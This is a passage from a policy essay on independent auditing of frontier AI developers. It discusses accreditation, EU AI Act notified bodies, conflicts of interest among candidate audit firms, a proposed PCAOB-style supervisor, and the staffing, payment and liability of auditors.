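An accreditation body then checks the certifier by examining its files and staff and watching some of its auditors at work. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete with other countries' bodies, so a certifier can't easily choose a lenient one. But accreditation is voluntary for ISO/IEC 42001, so an unaccredited certifier can still sell certificates. Accreditors also generally watch audits instead of repeating them, so the certifier usually knows which audits they will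 see. This makes accreditation a weaker check than the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat.

A certifier that wants to assess AI systems under EU law also needs a national authority to designate it as a notified body. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not offer consultancy that could compromise their independence, and they need qualified permanent staff, safeguards for confidential information and liability insurance. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, and the Commission can investigate doubts about a body's competence.

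The provider still chooses its notified body, as PIP did, but the Act makes it harder to shop around. A provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse or withdraw an approval. For some biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, the provider has no choice, because a public authority does the assessment.

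There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of the bodies accredited to certify AI management systems. Each national accreditation body keeps its own list, and a certifier accredited for one standard isn't necessarily accredited for another. For instance, an online shop that sells ISO/IEC 42006 advertises BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV as accredited certifiers without specifying whether their accreditation covers AI, so a buyer should check the scope of a certifier's accreditation with the accreditation body. A firm figure for notified bodies under the AI Act is equally hard to find. EU legislators evidently expected a shortage, since they temporarily allowed bodies designated under product laws to assess AI.

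### Who could review a frontier developer

A frontier developer needs a reviewer who understands its models, knows how to audit and can be trusted with its secrets. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on these and other criteria:

| Type of firm | Examples | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting | KPMG, EY, PwC, Deloitte | Low | High | High |
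| AI evaluation | METR, Apollo Research | High | Low | Medium |
| Consulting | McKinsey, Accenture | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit | BABL AI, Holistic AI | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit | NCC Group, Mandiant | Low | Medium | High |
| Law | Latham & Watkins, Freshfields | Low | Medium | Medium |

None of them is rated high in all three columns. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from 2025, and at least one is out of date. The researchers gave evaluation firms a low rating for compliance reviews because no such firm had yet done one, but METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

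The table also leaves out some differences between auditors. The AI audit firms mostly examine products built on other companies' models, so a reviewer who is good at checking a hiring tool may not know how to assess a frontier laboratory. In many countries lawyers can keep their findings confidential under legal privilege, which may encourage staff to talk but also helps a company hide an embarrassing report.

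The accounting firms have commercial ties to the developers they might audit. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's business products in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give its staff around the world access to Anthropic's Claude. Each deal would give the firm something to lose if its report damaged the developer, though an honest audit would still be possible.

Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combinations. An accounting firm could plan the review, test the records and keep the evidence secure, while an evaluation firm reran the safety tests. This pair would be rated high in every column, but each partner might assume the other has checked something when neither has. For example, the accountants might confirm that the developer approved a release according to its rules, and the evaluators might confirm that the model passed its tests, without either checking that the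 developer released the same model it tested.

Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including the work of subcontractors. The lead auditor should hold no shares in the developer, but specialists who hold shares could still contribute if they disclosed them. This is a sensible compromise because many of the best-qualified people have worked for a frontier company and own shares in it.

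### The accord's missing definition

Desai thinks the main gap in the White House accord is that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and an independent check on the quality of audits.

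Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also asks for rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he argues that a credible audit market protects the public, and protects auditors who do the work properly from competitors who undercut them.

Both executives work for firms that would probably gain from such rules. Schellman, which Desai heads, sells accredited AI audits, and a requirement for accreditation would exclude some of its rivals. But Sullivan's worry about undercutting is well founded. In Gujarat, auditors who skipped the measurements could charge less than it cost to take them honestly, and a plant that wanted a good report had no reason to pay more.

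Deciding which qualifications to require is harder. If the government required accreditation and years of formal auditing, it might exclude METR, which has done the most searching reviews so far, but requiring experience of testing frontier models might exclude most accountants. Desai accepts that neither technical nor auditing skill qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, which suggests setting requirements for the team as a whole, as ISO/IEC 42006 partly does.

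Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, prohibits payment that depends on an evaluation's results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The six companies could adopt AEF-1 before the year ends, without waiting for the government. Readers would then know when an auditor depends on her client, but disclosure would not end that dependence.

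Some researchers would go further and rely less on paid auditors. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) warns of "audit washing", in which auditors under contract cater to their clients. The paper classifies contracted auditors as second parties, although ISO/IEC would count them as third parties. It reserves "third party" for those with no contract with the developer, such as journalists, academics and civil society groups, and argues that EU law should give these groups access to data and models.

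Outsiders such as journalists can catch problems that paid auditors miss, but they can't check everything. A journalist doesn't lose a client by publishing bad news, and she can investigate harms that no standard mentions. With enough access, she could test a hiring model on thousands of CVs. But she would struggle to find out who overruled a failed test, and few developers would show her their security arrangements.

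### Supervising the auditors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their work and punish failures. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for frontier AI. They suggest keeping it independent through varied sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Governments would approve its standards, and the body could fine auditors or withdraw their credentials.

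Supervision doesn't guarantee good audits. The PCAOB reported that in 2023, two decades after its creation, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but many such deficiencies could go unnoticed where nobody inspects the audits.

Brundage and colleagues suggest, as one way to inspect auditors, having a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This comes closest to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would also produce evidence, still lacking in AI, on how well whole audits agree. The main objection is that it would occupy scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, including between 21 and 50 at METR and over 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security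 Institute.

METR's investigation of automated research at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Suppose auditors examined ten questions of that size each year at each of the six companies in the accord. At 46 working weeks a year, this would take

6 × 10 × 27.5 / 46 ≈ 36 people,

and repeating a fifth of the work would take about seven more. The industry could spare 43 people out of a few hundred, though not easily, because the same people also design new tests and work for governments. The supervisor would want to recruit from the same group. Money is a much smaller obstacle. Even if each company's audit cost $5 million, repeating a fifth of the work would add only $1 million per company.

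Brundage and colleagues propose enlarging the pool of auditors by training academics and creating several grades of accreditation, so that a biologist could assess one kind of risk without qualifying as a lead auditor. This would take time, but a supervisor could start checking audits sooner by repeating only the parts that the main conclusion depends on.

Payment is harder to reform. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An audit firm that worked only for the six companies in the accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

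They list several other ways to pay for audits. A regulator could run a common fund, the industry could pay a levy, or insurers or large customers could hire the auditors. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate assessments, but only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $100 million loses no more from a disaster that costs $10 billion than from one that costs $100 million. A fund that also assigned the auditors would be closest to the system that worked in Gujarat and would suit catastrophic risks better than insurance. But it would give whoever controlled it power over the auditors, so a government that wanted a favourable report on a national champion could assign a lenient auditor.

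Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these models. In January 2026 they called for urgent research and for progress by the end of the year. The companies in the accord are due to hire their auditors by then, and the accord does not bar them from choosing and paying the auditors themselves.

Auditors may also turn down the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to carry insurance in proportion to their clients' revenue, but a developer with $20 billion in revenue might pay an auditor only $1 million. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice, but warn against leaving victims with nobody to sue. PIP's victims would have been in that position if French law had shielded TÜV completely. Legislators could instead adapt the Cour de cassation's rule by protecting auditors who investigate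 signs of a fault but reach the wrong conclusion, while keeping those who ignore such signs liable.
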